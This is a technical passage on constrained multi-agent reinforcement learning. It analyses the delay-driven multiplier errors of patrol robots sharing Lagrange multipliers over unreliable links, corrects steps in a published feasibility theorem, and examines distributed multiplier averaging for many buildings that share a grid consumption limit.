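Let $W$ be the time that a report needs to cross $d$ links. If a rollout has $l$ steps left when a robot visits a region, a distant teammate misses the report with probability at most $P(W > l)$. Adding up over the rollout, the expected number of steps that the teammate misses is at most

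$$\sum_{l=0}^{T_0-1} P(W > l) \ \le\ \mathbb{E}[W] \ =\ \frac{d}{p}.$$

Each rollout therefore adds at most $\eta d/(T_0 p)$ to the expected error in a multiplier. With $d = 4$ and $p = 0.5$, this bound is 0.04, which corresponds to 8 missing steps.

The figure $d/p$ can be far too high when some links are worse than others. Stich, Perner and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence Time Distributions for Max-Consensus over Unreliable Networks*, examined a five-node network in which one link fails 90 per cent of the time. The bound based on the diameter and the worst link is 30 steps, but information needs at most 3.76 steps on average because it can take another route. However, $d/p$ underestimates the time until everyone has the information. As Stich and colleagues point out, the last of several neighbours hears later on average than any given one. If a robot has four neighbours and each link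 works half the time, each neighbour waits 2 steps on average, but the last of the four to hear waits 3.5.

Assuming that a link is available independently at each step can greatly underestimate delay. Two robots that repeatedly spend 300 steps in contact and then 700 apart are in contact 30 per cent of the time. An independent link with $p = 0.3$ would give an average delay of 3.3 steps, but the average for these robots is about 245, because the 70 per cent of reports made while they are apart wait about 350 steps on average.

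### Why the multipliers have to forget

With random links, no fixed waiting time guarantees that every report has arrived. In the 2025 scheme, each robot updates its multipliers once, at the end of the rollout, and then discards the reports, so any error stays in the multiplier. The expected error can grow by up to 0.04 per rollout and could reach 16 after 400 rollouts.

To stop this growth, the robots shrink the old multiplier by a factor $1-\alpha$ at each update:

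$$\lambda^n_{m,k+1} = \max\big\{0,\ (1-\alpha)\lambda^n_{m,k} + \eta\,(c_m - \bar R^n_{m,k})\big\}.$$

Here $\bar R^n_{m,k}$ is the share of rollout $k$ for which robot $n$ knows that someone was in the region. Let $e_k$ be the expected error in a robot's copy after $k$ rollouts. The floor at zero never moves two numbers further apart, so

$$e_{k+1} \ \le\ (1-\alpha)\,e_k + \frac{\eta d}{T_0\,p}.$$

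If all copies start equal, repeating this step produces a geometric series:

$$e_k \ \le\ \frac{\eta d}{T_0\,p}\Big[1 + (1-\alpha) + (1-\alpha)^2 + \dots\Big] \ =\ \frac{\eta d}{\alpha\, T_0\, p}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, the expected error in the example stays below 4 however long the robots run.

The price is that the robots also forget real deficits. With $\alpha = 0.01$, half of a past deficit has vanished from the multiplier after 69 rollouts. For a multiplier to stay around some level $\lambda$, new deficits have to replace what the contraction removes, so $\eta\,(c - \bar r) = \alpha\lambda$ and the region's long-run share is

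$$\bar r = c - \frac{\alpha\lambda}{\eta}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.5$, a region that needs an average multiplier of 1 to attract enough visits ends up 2 percentage points short. If it needs a multiplier of 10, it ends up 20 points short.

Each robot can use the same calculation to check the team's coverage. A robot's reports never overstate coverage, so the true long-run share for region $m$ is at least $c_m$ minus $\alpha/\eta$ times the average of the robot's own multiplier for that region. This bound holds for any network and any policy.

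The error limit of 4 is pessimistic. A robot's copy is never below the full-information value, so when the copy reaches zero, the full-information value is also zero and the error disappears.

The 2024 correction might also make most of the contraction unnecessary. With $d = 4$ and $p = 0.5$, if the robots kept their reports for one more 100-step rollout, the chance that a report was still missing would be about $10^{-25}$, and the expected error would stay near 0.04 with almost no contraction. Neither paper analyses this combination, and it would help less where robots lose contact for hundreds of steps at a time.

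### The feasibility theorem

The 2025 theorem compares three vectors of coverage. $V$ is the long-run coverage under the ideal policy for $\lambda$. $V_P$ is the expected coverage in a rollout when the trained robots all use $\lambda$, and $V_R$ is the same quantity when each robot uses its own copy. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The training was good enough that $\lambda\cdot(V - V_P) \le \beta\|\lambda\| + \epsilon$.
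- Disagreement has a limited effect: $\|V_P - V_R\| \le L \max_n \|\lambda^n - \lambda\|_\infty$. The right-hand side contains the largest error in any robot's copy of any multiplier, and $L$ is the policy's Lipschitz constant.
- Every region is a controlled-invariant set, so a robot can stay there as long as it likes.

The thresholds must again satisfy the conditions of Lemma 1. The theorem also requires

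$$\delta = 1 - c_{\max} - M(\beta+\epsilon) > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha \ \ge\ \frac{\eta d}{p\,T_0}\cdot\frac{ML}{\delta}.$$

Then, with probability one,

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_m(S_t) \ \ge\ c_m - \sqrt{\alpha M} \quad\text{for every } m.$$

So $\alpha$ must be large enough to keep the robots' copies close together, but a larger $\alpha$ permits a larger shortfall. Longer rollouts and better links allow a smaller $\alpha$.

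The proof starts from Lemma 1, which implies that $\lambda\cdot(V-c) \ge (1-c_{\max})\|\lambda\|/\sqrt{M}$ for the ideal policy. Training errors and disagreement use up part of this margin. The condition on $\alpha$ ensures that they do not use up all of it, so $\lambda\cdot(V_R - c) \ge 0$. Squaring the update then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\lambda_{k+1}\|^2 \,\big|\, \text{the past}\big] \ \le\ (1-\alpha)^2\|\lambda_k\|^2 + \eta^2 M.$$

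The last term accounts for each of the $M$ regions missing or exceeding its threshold by up to 1. Applying the inequality repeatedly over many rollouts limits the expected value of $\|\lambda_k\|^2$ to $\eta^2M/\alpha$, so the average multiplier is at most $\eta\sqrt{M/\alpha}$. The shortfall is $\alpha/\eta$ times this average, so it is at most $\sqrt{\alpha M}$.

(The proof treats $\epsilon$ as if it were multiplied by $\|\lambda\|$, which is safe only when $\|\lambda\| \ge 1$. In the five-robot experiment below, correcting this would raise the permitted shortfall only from 0.245 to about 0.25.)

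The step of the proof that goes from expectations to trajectories needs replacing. It relies on the lemma that if the expected multipliers average at most $C$, so do the multipliers along almost every trajectory. This is false in general, for the same reason that the coin-tossing robot failed. If a coin toss fixes a quantity at either 0 or $2C$ forever, its expected average is $C$, but it averages $2C$ along half of its trajectories.

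The theorem's conclusion holds without that lemma, because the inequality for $\|\lambda_{k+1}\|^2$ holds in every rollout, whatever happened before. Averaging it along one trajectory leaves only bounded random deviations with mean zero given the past. Their average tends to zero with probability one, so the same bound holds for almost every trajectory.

### Aiming higher to meet the original thresholds

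A team that must meet the full thresholds can replace $c_m$ with $c_m + \sqrt{\alpha M}$ in its updates. Subtracting the permitted shortfall then leaves a guarantee of $c_m$. This is the theorem's corollary, and it requires the raised thresholds to meet the theorem's conditions.

Adding $\sqrt{\alpha M}$ to each of $M$ thresholds raises their sum by $M\sqrt{\alpha M} = M^{3/2}\sqrt{\alpha}$. The printed corollary omits the square root on $\alpha$ and has $M^{3/2}\alpha$, which makes its condition too weak. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $M = 6$, the printed term is 0.15 and the correct one is 1.47.

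The difference matters if, for example, five robots must cover each of six regions 60 per cent of the time. The thresholds add up to 3.6, and $3.6 + 0.15$ is below the limit of 4. But the raised thresholds are 0.845 each and add up to 5.07, which is more than five robots can cover. The thresholds of the five-robot patrol add up to 2.1 and pass even with the correct term, since $2.1 + 1.47 = 3.57$ is below 4.

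### Five robots and six regions

The 2025 experiment uses the five-robot patrol with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6. The floor plan measures 30 by 14 metres, and each region is a circle with a radius of one metre. A separate navigation controller drives each robot to the region its policy selects. The robots started with all multipliers at zero and used $\alpha = 0.01$, $\eta = 0.5$ and $T_0 = 100$. The team ran the patrol five times for 40,000 steps (400 rollouts) and met all six requirements every time.

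The robots divided the work sensibly. Four of them each spent most of their time in one of the four most demanding regions, and the fifth mainly served the two least demanding ones, which are in neighbouring rooms.

The network did not follow the model. Two robots could communicate at any distance with a line of sight, and through walls within 5 metres, so contact depended on where the robots went. The fifth robot was often cut off from the rest, and in a sample of 1,000 steps all five were in contact only twice. An isolated robot's multipliers for all the other regions rise, which draws it out of its own region and often back into contact. In one recorded path, a robot entered a room, came into view of the teammate covering that room, and turned towards the region with the highest threshold.

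With these settings the theorem permits a shortfall of $\sqrt{0.01 \times 6} = 0.245$, so it gives no guarantee for the two lowest thresholds. The proof could be tighter in two places. It replaces $1-(1-\alpha)^2$, which is almost $2\alpha$, with $\alpha$. It also assumes that every region can miss or exceed its threshold by as much as 1 in each rollout, although a region with threshold 0.6 can miss it by at most 0.6 and exceed it by at most 0.4. Using the exact values lowers the permitted shortfall to 0.121.

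| Threshold | Share guaranteed by the theorem | Share guaranteed with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | None |
| 0.2 | None | 0.079 |
| 0.3 | 0.055 | 0.179 |
| 0.4 | 0.155 | 0.279 |
| 0.5 | 0.255 | 0.379 |
| 0.6 | 0.355 | 0.479 |

Even these guarantees depend on the condition on $\alpha$. With perfect training, $\delta = 0.4$ and the condition becomes

$$0.01 \ \ge\ \frac{0.5}{100}\cdot\frac{d}{p}\cdot\frac{6L}{0.4}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{L\,d}{p} \ \le\ 0.133.$$

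Since $d/p$ is at least 1, $L$ can be at most 0.133 even if all the robots are always in contact. With $d = 4$ and $p = 0.5$, it can be at most 0.017.

The robots therefore did much better than the theorem guarantees, meeting the full thresholds within a limited time and on a network that the model does not cover. But five successes in five runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The task was also fairly easy, since even robots that chose regions independently at random could have met the thresholds.

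A further test shows that these particular policies did need communication. When the communication range through walls varied from 1 to 6 metres, the team met the threshold in every region only at ranges above about 4 metres.

A simple calculation suggests why. A robot with no contact acts as if it had to do the whole patrol alone, which is impossible. If travel takes no time and the robot always goes to the region with the largest multiplier, it ends up spending about 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of its time in the four most demanding regions and none in the other two. Five such robots would exceed the four highest thresholds and leave the other two regions empty.

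### Robots that switch sharply

If $L$ is small, changing the multipliers hardly changes the team's coverage. But the method works because robots switch regions when the ranking of the multipliers changes, and in the three-state problem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues this switch was all-or-nothing.

The 2025 paper justifies the assumption by noting that a neural network with bounded weights and standard activation functions has a finite $L$. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026), in which agents average their multipliers with their neighbours', makes a similar assumption for similar reasons. But the theorem needs $L$ to be small as well as finite.

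In the five-robot experiment, the theorem's other conditions rule out such a small $L$. The ideal team leaves region 6 empty when the multipliers are $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and region 1 empty when they are $(0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. For $\delta$ to be positive, $\beta + \epsilon$ must be below 0.067. With training errors that small, the trained team must cover region 1 at least 85 per cent of the time in the first case and at most 15 per cent in the second, and the reverse for region 6. The coverage vector then changes by at least 0.99 while no multiplier changes by more than 0.5, so $L$ is at least about 2.

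That is 15 times the limit of 0.133. Removing an unnecessary factor of $\sqrt{M}$ from the proof raises the limit only to 0.33. No policy can meet all the conditions at these settings, so the theorem does not apply to the experiment, even with a perfect network.

Halving the step size $\eta$ halves every multiplier and every error. Only the ratios between multipliers matter here, so the robots behave exactly as before, even though a smaller step size should help according to the condition on $\alpha$. Longer rollouts and better links do help, because they make the errors smaller relative to the multipliers.

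The 2024 proof instead handles switching by using the fact that when two multipliers change order, the best assignment changes, but its weighted value changes only by the difference between the multipliers, which is tiny near a tie. This argument works if all the robots use the same multipliers, even slightly wrong ones, but it can fail if their copies differ.

Suppose the true multipliers are $(5.00, 4.99, 0)$, so that robot 1 should take region 1 and robot 2 region 2. Robot 2 has missed a few reports about region 2, so its multiplier for that region is 5.01 instead of 4.99. It therefore ranks region 1 second and goes there, and so does robot 1. This error of 0.02 leaves region 2 empty for a whole rollout and halves the team's weighted coverage. Robots that mostly keep to their own regions, as in the five-robot experiment, are probably less prone to this. *Throughput Optimal and Fast Near-Optimal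 Scheduling with Heterogeneously Delayed Network-State Information* (2015) considers a related problem, in which each wireless transmitter learns the queue lengths with a different delay.

### Average errors and single trajectories

The proof needs $\lambda\cdot(V_R - c) \ge 0$ in every rollout, whatever has happened before. But it derives this from a bound on the expected error, $\eta d/(\alpha T_0 p)$, which the actual error can exceed. If $p$ is below 1, every link will, with probability one, have infinitely many outages of 1,000 steps or more, during which the inequality can fail.

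The assumption about $L$ also involves the worst error across all robots and regions, which is larger on average than the error in one robot's copy of one multiplier. Similarly, the last of several neighbours to receive a message gets it later, on average, than any particular neighbour does.

The argument can be repaired, although the 2025 paper does not do so. In each rollout, take the amount by which $L$ times the worst error exceeds the margin $(1-c_{\max})/\sqrt{M} - \beta - \epsilon$, or zero if it does not. Let $s$ be the root mean square of these amounts over a long run. Keeping the extra term in the squared update and averaging along a trajectory gives a permitted shortfall of

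$$s + \sqrt{s^2 + \alpha M}.$$

If the errors never exceed the margin, $s$ is zero and the bound is the same as the original. With $s = 0.05$ and the experiment's settings, the permitted shortfall rises from 0.245 to 0.30. In the 2025 model, the links fail independently of what the robots do, so $s$ has a fixed upper limit with probability one. The guarantee therefore still holds for almost every trajectory, but it permits a larger shortfall.

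To estimate $s$, a designer needs to know how often long delays occur as well as the average delay. Stich and colleagues compute the full distribution of delays when links fail independently. Their method is exact for networks without loops and gives an upper bound on the delay for networks with loops.

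## Sharing one resource limit among many independent agents

Patrol robots have to train as a team because the value of a visit depends on where the other robots are. Agents in some large teams don't depend on each other in this way. For example, a building that draws power does not change the state of the building next door, although both use the same grid. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues designed a method for such teams and ran it with up to 1,000 agents after 27 minutes of training.

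They make three assumptions. No agent's actions affect another agent's state, which is what "separable dynamics" means. Each agent chooses its actions from its own state alone. The team's reward and its consumption are both sums of individual contributions. If $V_0^i$ is agent $i$'s long-run average reward and $V_1^i$ its average consumption, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^N} \ \big(V_0^1 + \dots + V_0^N\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_1^1 + \dots + V_1^N \le c.$$

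The constraint is now a ceiling, so its multiplier rises when the team consumes too much.

### One price and N separate problems

Giving each agent an equal share of the limit splits the Lagrangian into one term per agent:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^N V_0^i + \lambda\Big(c - \sum_{i=1}^N V_1^i\Big) = \sum_{i=1}^N \Big[V_0^i + \lambda\Big(\frac{c}{N} - V_1^i\Big)\Big].$$

For a given $\lambda$, agent $i$ only has to maximise $V_0^i - \lambda V_1^i$. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which $\lambda$ is subtracted from the agent's reward for every unit it consumes. The agent needs no information about the other agents beyond the value of $\lambda$.

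Planning researchers used such prices before reinforcement learning researchers did. *Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes* (de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which each agent plans alone against the current prices. A central linear program then mixes the resulting policies and sets new prices. When planning ends, each agent draws one policy from its mixture and keeps it for the whole run.

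This has the same fault as the coin-tossing robot when there is only one agent, but when many agents draw independently, their deviations from the average mostly cancel. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.3 probability of drawing a policy that uses one unit per step, and otherwise draws one that uses nothing. Across runs, total consumption per step then has a mean of 300 units and a standard deviation of only 14.5.

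### Why the duality gap vanishes

Let $y_i(s,a)$ be the share of time that agent $i$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Zhang, Hong and Wang (2025), in *ID policy (with reassignment) is asymptotically optimal for heterogeneous weakly-coupled MDPs*, write the problem with an average limit as a linear program in these shares. In the notation used here, it is

$$\max_{y}\ \sum_{i,s,a} r_0^i(s,a)\,y_i(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i,s,a} r_1^i(s,a)\,y_i(s,a) \le c,$$

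$$\sum_{a} y_i(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} P_i(s \mid s',a')\,y_i(s',a') \quad\text{for every } i \text{ and } s.$$

Each agent's shares must also be non-negative and add up to 1. Every condition is linear, and only the resource limit involves more than one agent. Averaging two allowed solutions, agent by agent, gives another allowed solution, so the combined set is convex and the program has no duality gap.

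The quadratic independence condition that Chen and colleagues found for general teams does not appear. It concerns how often the agents take particular actions at the same time, and the expected value of a sum does not depend on that. A controller that saw every agent's state could therefore achieve no better long-run averages than agents that choose separately. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues cite the single-agent theorem of Paternain and colleagues for the zero gap, and the linear program supplies the step from one agent to a team. (For long-run averages, it also matters which states each agent can reach, as it does with one agent.)

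The program is also small. With 1,000 agents that each have 100 states and five actions, it has 500,000 variables, while a table over joint states and actions would have about $10^{2699}$ entries. But solving it directly requires known transition probabilities and finitely many states.

Even with a zero gap, ties remain a problem. Suppose ten identical buildings each gain 1 from every unit of power, can use at most one unit per step, and together may use an average of three units per step. If the multiplier is below 1, all ten draw power, and if it is above 1, none do. At exactly 1, every choice is equally good. No fixed multiplier leads the buildings to use three units, so Amaya-Corredor and colleagues train policies that take the multiplier as an input, following Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, and keep changing it during deployment.

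### Averaging with neighbours

Agents train without communicating. Each agent draws a multiplier $\lambda$ at random at the start of an episode and learns to maximise $r_0^i - \lambda r_1^i$ for that value. Agents of the same type can share one policy.

In deployment, each agent keeps its own copy $\lambda^i$ of the multiplier, starting from zero, and repeats three steps:

1. It acts for one time step using its policy for $\lambda^i$.
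2. It compares its consumption with an equal share of the limit and updates its copy:
$$\lambda^i \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda^i + \eta\,(r_1^i - c/N)\}.$$
3. It moves its copy a fraction $\kappa$ of the way towards the average of its neighbours' copies:
$$\lambda^i \leftarrow (1-\kappa)\,\lambda^i + \frac{\kappa}{|\mathcal{N}_i|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_i}\lambda^j.$$

Each agent raises its copy when it uses more than its equal share and lowers it when it uses less. Averaging lets these changes cancel, so an agent can exceed its share by using what others leave over. Each agent sends its neighbours a single number. The patrol robots combined their reports by taking the maximum, but here the agents average because everyone's consumption counts.

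In *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024), agents also agree on multipliers, but they learn their policies at the same time and update the multipliers much more slowly. The analysis assumes that learning leads to a unique policy for each value of the multipliers and establishes feasibility only under a further condition.

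### A bound on the violation

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues first bound the disagreement. Let $\bar\lambda$ be the average of the copies, weighted by each agent's number of neighbours. If the agents average $q$ times per update, the distance between the list of copies and $\bar\lambda$ is eventually at most

$$\delta = \frac{\rho^q}{1-\rho^q}\,\eta\,\sigma.$$

Here $\sigma$ bounds how unequal the agents' consumption is. One round of averaging multiplies disagreement by $\rho$, which is between 0 and 1 and is smaller in well-connected networks. Each update adds at most $\eta\sigma$ of new disagreement, and averaging then multiplies the total by $\rho^q$, so the bound on disagreement after many updates is a geometric series.

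To get from disagreement to consumption, they assume that changing a multiplier by one unit changes an agent's average consumption by at most $L$. If each trained policy is also within $\epsilon$ of the ideal one, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^N V_1^i \ \le\ c + L\sqrt{N}\,\delta + N\epsilon.$$

More rounds of averaging, a better-connected network or a smaller $\eta$ reduces the middle term, and better training reduces the last one. If the agents' consumption stays equally varied as the team grows, $\sigma$ also grows with $\sqrt{N}$, so the middle term grows in proportion to $N$ rather than $\sqrt{N}$. The limit $c$ usually grows in proportion to $N$ too, so the violation relative to $c$ need not get worse.

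The bound on the disagreement, $\delta$, grows as the network becomes less connected. With one round of averaging and a small $\kappa$, $\delta$ is roughly $(\eta/\kappa)\,\sigma/\Lambda$, where $\Lambda$ measures connectivity. $\Lambda$ is slightly above 1 for a fully connected network and about 0.00002 for 1,000 agents in a ring. With $\eta = \kappa$, $\delta$ for the ring is about 50,000 times $\sigma$.

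This result is weaker than an almost-sure guarantee because it bounds expected averages, not the average along each trajectory, and allows a permanent violation. It also assumes that $\bar\lambda$ converges to the best central multiplier $\lambda^\star$ and that the central policy at $\lambda^\star$ is feasible. The second assumption can fail in the ten-building example, where all the buildings may draw power when the multiplier is 1. Their consumption also jumps at that value, so no finite $L$ exists. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues acknowledge that exact policies in finite problems jump in this way, and rely on neural networks to smooth the response.

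### What the updates enforce in every run

A stronger result seems to be available when all agents have the same number of neighbours, though the paper does not give it. Averaging then leaves the sum of the copies unchanged, so only the consumption updates and the floor at zero can change it. Adding up $K$ updates, as in the single-agent argument, gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^N r_{1,k}^i \ \le\ c + \frac{1}{\eta K}\sum_{i=1}^N \lambda_K^i.$$

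This holds in every run, however much the copies disagree and however badly the agents are trained. If the multipliers stay bounded, average consumption falls to the full limit $c$. Disagreement between the copies is bounded because consumption is bounded. So if some set of policies stays strictly below the limit and the other assumptions of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues hold, their argument should show that the multipliers do not grow in proportion to time. The limit would then hold almost surely, and disagreement would only reduce the team's reward.

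When agents have different numbers of neighbours, averaging preserves the sum of the multiplier copies weighted by number of neighbours, so the updates limit a weighted total of consumption instead of the actual total. Suppose buildings A, B and C stand in a line and may use 3 units between them. B has two neighbours and the others have one each, so their weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If A and C use 2 units each and B uses none, the weighted average is 1, which equals an equal share of the limit. The multipliers therefore do not tend to rise, although the buildings are using 4 units.

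So $\bar\lambda$ need not approach $\lambda^\star$ on such a network, even if the agents agree perfectly. Dividing each agent's update in step 2 by its number of neighbours would restore the intended limit.

### Seven buildings and a 27 per cent limit

In the experiments, each agent controls a building with solar panels and a battery. It sees the building's current demand, the battery's charge and the price of electricity, and decides how much energy to take from the grid and from the battery. It aims to minimise the building's electricity bill. The main test has seven buildings in two weakly connected groups. One building in each group has twice the demand of the others.

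Average grid consumption must stay below 27 per cent of peak demand, or 47.14 kWh per time step. The agents can meet this limit trivially by postponing demand, so each building also has a local constraint that all its demand is met in the long run. The multiplier for this constraint, $\nu$, is separate for each building and can be positive or negative.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues ran the same trained policies for 3,000 steps with and without averaging. Both versions kept grid consumption below the limit. The backlog of postponed demand stabilised with averaging, but without it the backlog kept growing and the multipliers of the two high-demand buildings rose to their cap of 15.

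The cause is probably the equal shares. Without averaging, each building must stay below $47.14/7 = 6.7$ kWh. In the successful runs, the team drew 44.9 kWh in total. If the two high-demand buildings drew twice as much as the others, they needed about 10 kWh each and the other five about 5 kWh each. A limit of 6.7 kWh per building would then be too low for the high-demand buildings and leave part of the other buildings' shares unused.

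On these figures, equal shares would be large enough only if the limit were at least 40 per cent of peak demand. This fits the further tests, in which the version without averaging failed at limits of 30 and 40 per cent. The version with averaging was feasible at both limits and infeasible only at 20 per cent.

The experiment therefore shows that equal quotas could not work for these buildings. Quotas proportional to demand, about 10.5 and 5.2 kWh, would probably have worked without any communication. The advantage of averaging is that nobody has to know the right quotas beforehand.

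### Comparison with a central multiplier

A second test compared the method with a controller that updates a single multiplier using the whole team's consumption at every step. Both versions met the limit in all ten of their runs. The distributed version's cost was 0.086 per cent higher on average, with a standard deviation of 0.075 percentage points. Because both versions used the same trained policies, this gap measures the effect of spreading the multiplier updates across the network, but not how far either version is from the best possible control.

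Average grid consumption was 44.887 kWh with the distributed controller and 44.888 kWh with the central one, even though the average multipliers were 1.49 and 2.11. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues conclude that the policies are robust to differences in $\lambda$. But the demand constraint leaves little room for consumption to differ, because whatever the batteries do not supply must come from the grid. If a higher $\lambda$ leads a building to buy too little energy, demand goes unmet and $\nu$ changes until the building buys enough. The two controllers could differ mainly in when they bought energy, and the small cost gap suggests they bought it at similarly priced times.

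The same experiment shows how loose the violation bound is. With $\nu$ held fixed, the measured value of $L$ was 8.44 kWh per unit of multiplier. With the consumption estimated above, $\sigma$ is at least 6 kWh. The experiment used $\eta = \kappa = 0.01$ and one round of averaging, so even in a fully connected network $\delta$ would be about 5. The permitted violation is then

$$8.44 \times \sqrt{7} \times 5 \approx 112 \text{ kWh},$$

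more than twice the limit. If the buildings all had equally many neighbours, the inequality for single runs would be much tighter. With final multipliers of about 1.5, it would allow an excess of only $7 \times 1.5/(0.01 \times 3000) = 0.35$ kWh after 3,000 steps.

### 414 fixed weightings

To test fixed weights, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues trained 414 sets of policies, each with a different fixed pair $(\lambda, \nu)$. Only seven kept consumption within the limit and prevented the backlog from growing. The working pairs followed no simple pattern. With $\lambda = 13$, for example, $\nu = -15$ and $\nu = -20$ worked, but none of the values they tested in between did.

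This agrees with the three-state monitoring problem, although some fixed weights did succeed here. The demand constraint is an equality, so a policy with fixed weights has to buy exactly the right amount of energy. If it buys slightly too little, nothing corrects the shortfall, whereas a changing $\nu$ would.

They then gave one of the seven working pairs, $(8, -8)$, to four established multi-agent algorithms that use centralised components in training. MAPPO and ISAC kept consumption near the limit, at a similar cost to the distributed method, while MASAC and MADDPG exceeded the limit. Weights that work with one learning algorithm may therefore fail with another. The comparison leaves open how the four algorithms would perform with changing multipliers.

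### From seven buildings to 1,000

The last test used 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 buildings. Execution time grew in proportion to the number of buildings, and the running averages of the buildings' multipliers converged to a common value at every size.

Training took the same amount of computation for every team, because there were only two types of building. Each type needed one policy, trained for a million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Training both policies took 26.7 minutes on a 16-core processor and about 5 GB of memory. A thousand different buildings would need a thousand policies, which would take about nine days to train on that machine at the same rate, though they could be trained in parallel.

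The scaling test measured execution time and multipliers. The cost comparison with a central controller covered only the seven buildings, so it is unknown how closely a team of 1,000 would match a central controller's costs.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues contrast their 1,000 agents with the few dozen that methods with centralised training can usually handle. Some other constrained methods also scale well. For example, *DeCOM* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) alternates between improving the reward and reducing constraint violations, and was tested with 500 agents.

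### An average limit does not prevent peaks

Grid operators often worry most about peaks, which a limit on long-run average consumption does not prevent. In the example of ten identical buildings, suppose all ten have the same multiplier. They all draw power when the multiplier is below 1, which raises it by $0.7\eta$ per step, and none do when it is above 1, which lowers it by $0.3\eta$. They therefore draw power 30 per cent of the time and use three units on average, as required, but their total consumption switches between ten units and zero. Identical buildings with the same multiplier act together, and because their consumption adds up, they have no incentive to take turns.

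De Nijs and colleagues note that a brief overload may only warm the equipment in some power grids but causes a blackout in others. For strict limits, they describe methods that reserve for each agent the most it could need at each step, so the agents never exceed the limit and don't need to communicate while acting. But reserved power can go unused, and the time to compute the best reservations can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

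Large teams can often meet a limit at every step with little loss. Zhang and colleagues first solve the linear program in which the limit holds only on average, which gives each agent an ideal policy. At each step, a central controller goes through the agents in a fixed order and lets as many as possible take their ideal actions without exceeding the limit. The others take an action that consumes none of the resource, so the method requires such an action in every state. Under mild conditions, the loss per agent shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$ as the number of agents $N$ grows, even if all the agents are different.

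*Achieving an O(1/N) Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves the bound on the loss for identical agents from order $1/\sqrt{N}$ to order $1/N$, under stronger conditions. Going from 100 agents to 10,000 then reduces the bound a hundredfold instead of tenfold. Both this method and the earlier one need known transition probabilities and a controller that can coordinate all the agents at every step.

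These rates also depend on the agents' states changing independently once their actions are chosen. Buildings in one district share the same weather, so their demand can rise together. This correlation can remove much of the benefit of a large team when the limit applies at every step. It does not affect a limit on the long-run average, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the terms are correlated.

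### What the assumptions exclude

Congestion violates the assumption of separable dynamics because one vehicle's route changes another's travel time. Collisions also violate it if one robot can block or damage another. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues note that their analysis does not cover cases such as robots handling an object together or navigating a shared space. In such cases, agents that agree on a multiplier may still act in incompatible ways.

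Electricity markets can break the assumption about rewards. The experiments take prices from recorded data, so no building's purchases affect what another pays. In a real market, a thousand buildings that all charge their batteries in the cheapest hour could raise that hour's price, so each building's cost would depend on what the others do.

Patrol robots that never block one another have separable dynamics, but the "at least one robot" reward is not a sum of individual rewards. If two robots each spend half their time in a region, they may cover it all the time by taking turns or only half the time by going together. Each robot's share of time is the same in both cases, so any sum of individual rewards is also the same. The two loading docks pose the same problem, since a robot achieves nothing there alone.

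A reward that depends on pairs of agents lies between these cases. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep the dynamics separable but add a penalty when two agents collide. The Lagrangian then splits into one term per pair instead of one per agent, and the agents must exchange messages to choose compatible actions. They tested this version with up to ten agents.

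## Larger teams when agents affect one another

A collision penalty discourages two agents from colliding but doesn't change how their actions move them. Real robots that meet in a doorway block each other, so each robot's next position depends on the other's. The dynamics are then coupled, and a shared multiplier no longer splits the team's problem into one problem per agent. Several methods recover part of that separation by leaving something out, and researchers have tested them with up to 500 agents. The main methods' guarantees cover expected totals or averages, so they are weaker than the almost-sure guarantee for the patrol robots.

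### The size of the joint problem

Suppose ten agents each have 20 states and five actions. Each agent then has 100 state-action pairs, and the team has $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ joint pairs. A table with one four-byte value per joint pair would take up 400 million terabytes.

Suppose the agents stand in a ring and each keeps a table that covers only itself and its two neighbours. Each table has $100^3$, or one million, entries, and all ten together take up 40 megabytes. An eleventh agent would make the joint table 100 times larger but would add only one more of these small tables. However, if each neighbourhood covered two agents on either side, the ten tables would take up 400 gigabytes.

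A neural network does not need a separate entry for each combination, but a central critic, the network that estimates values during training, must take in every agent's state and action and learn from samples how they interact. If each agent has its own central critic, the total number of inputs grows as $N^2$. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues say the complexity of centralised training grows quadratically or faster.

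### Ignoring agents more than κ links away

In many networks, agents mainly affect those near them. Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities*, draw a graph of these dependencies and choose a communication radius of $\kappa$ links. Each agent chooses its actions from the states of agents within that radius. To improve its policy, it uses

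$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i^{\kappa}} \big(\hat Q_{0,j} + \lambda_j \hat Q_{1,j}\big)$$

instead of the corresponding sum over the whole team. Here $\mathcal{N}_i^{\kappa}$ is the set of agents within $\kappa$ links of agent $i$, including itself. $\hat Q_{0,j}$ and $\hat Q_{1,j}$ estimate agent $j$'s future reward and future constraint value, using only the states and actions in agent $j$'s own neighbourhood.

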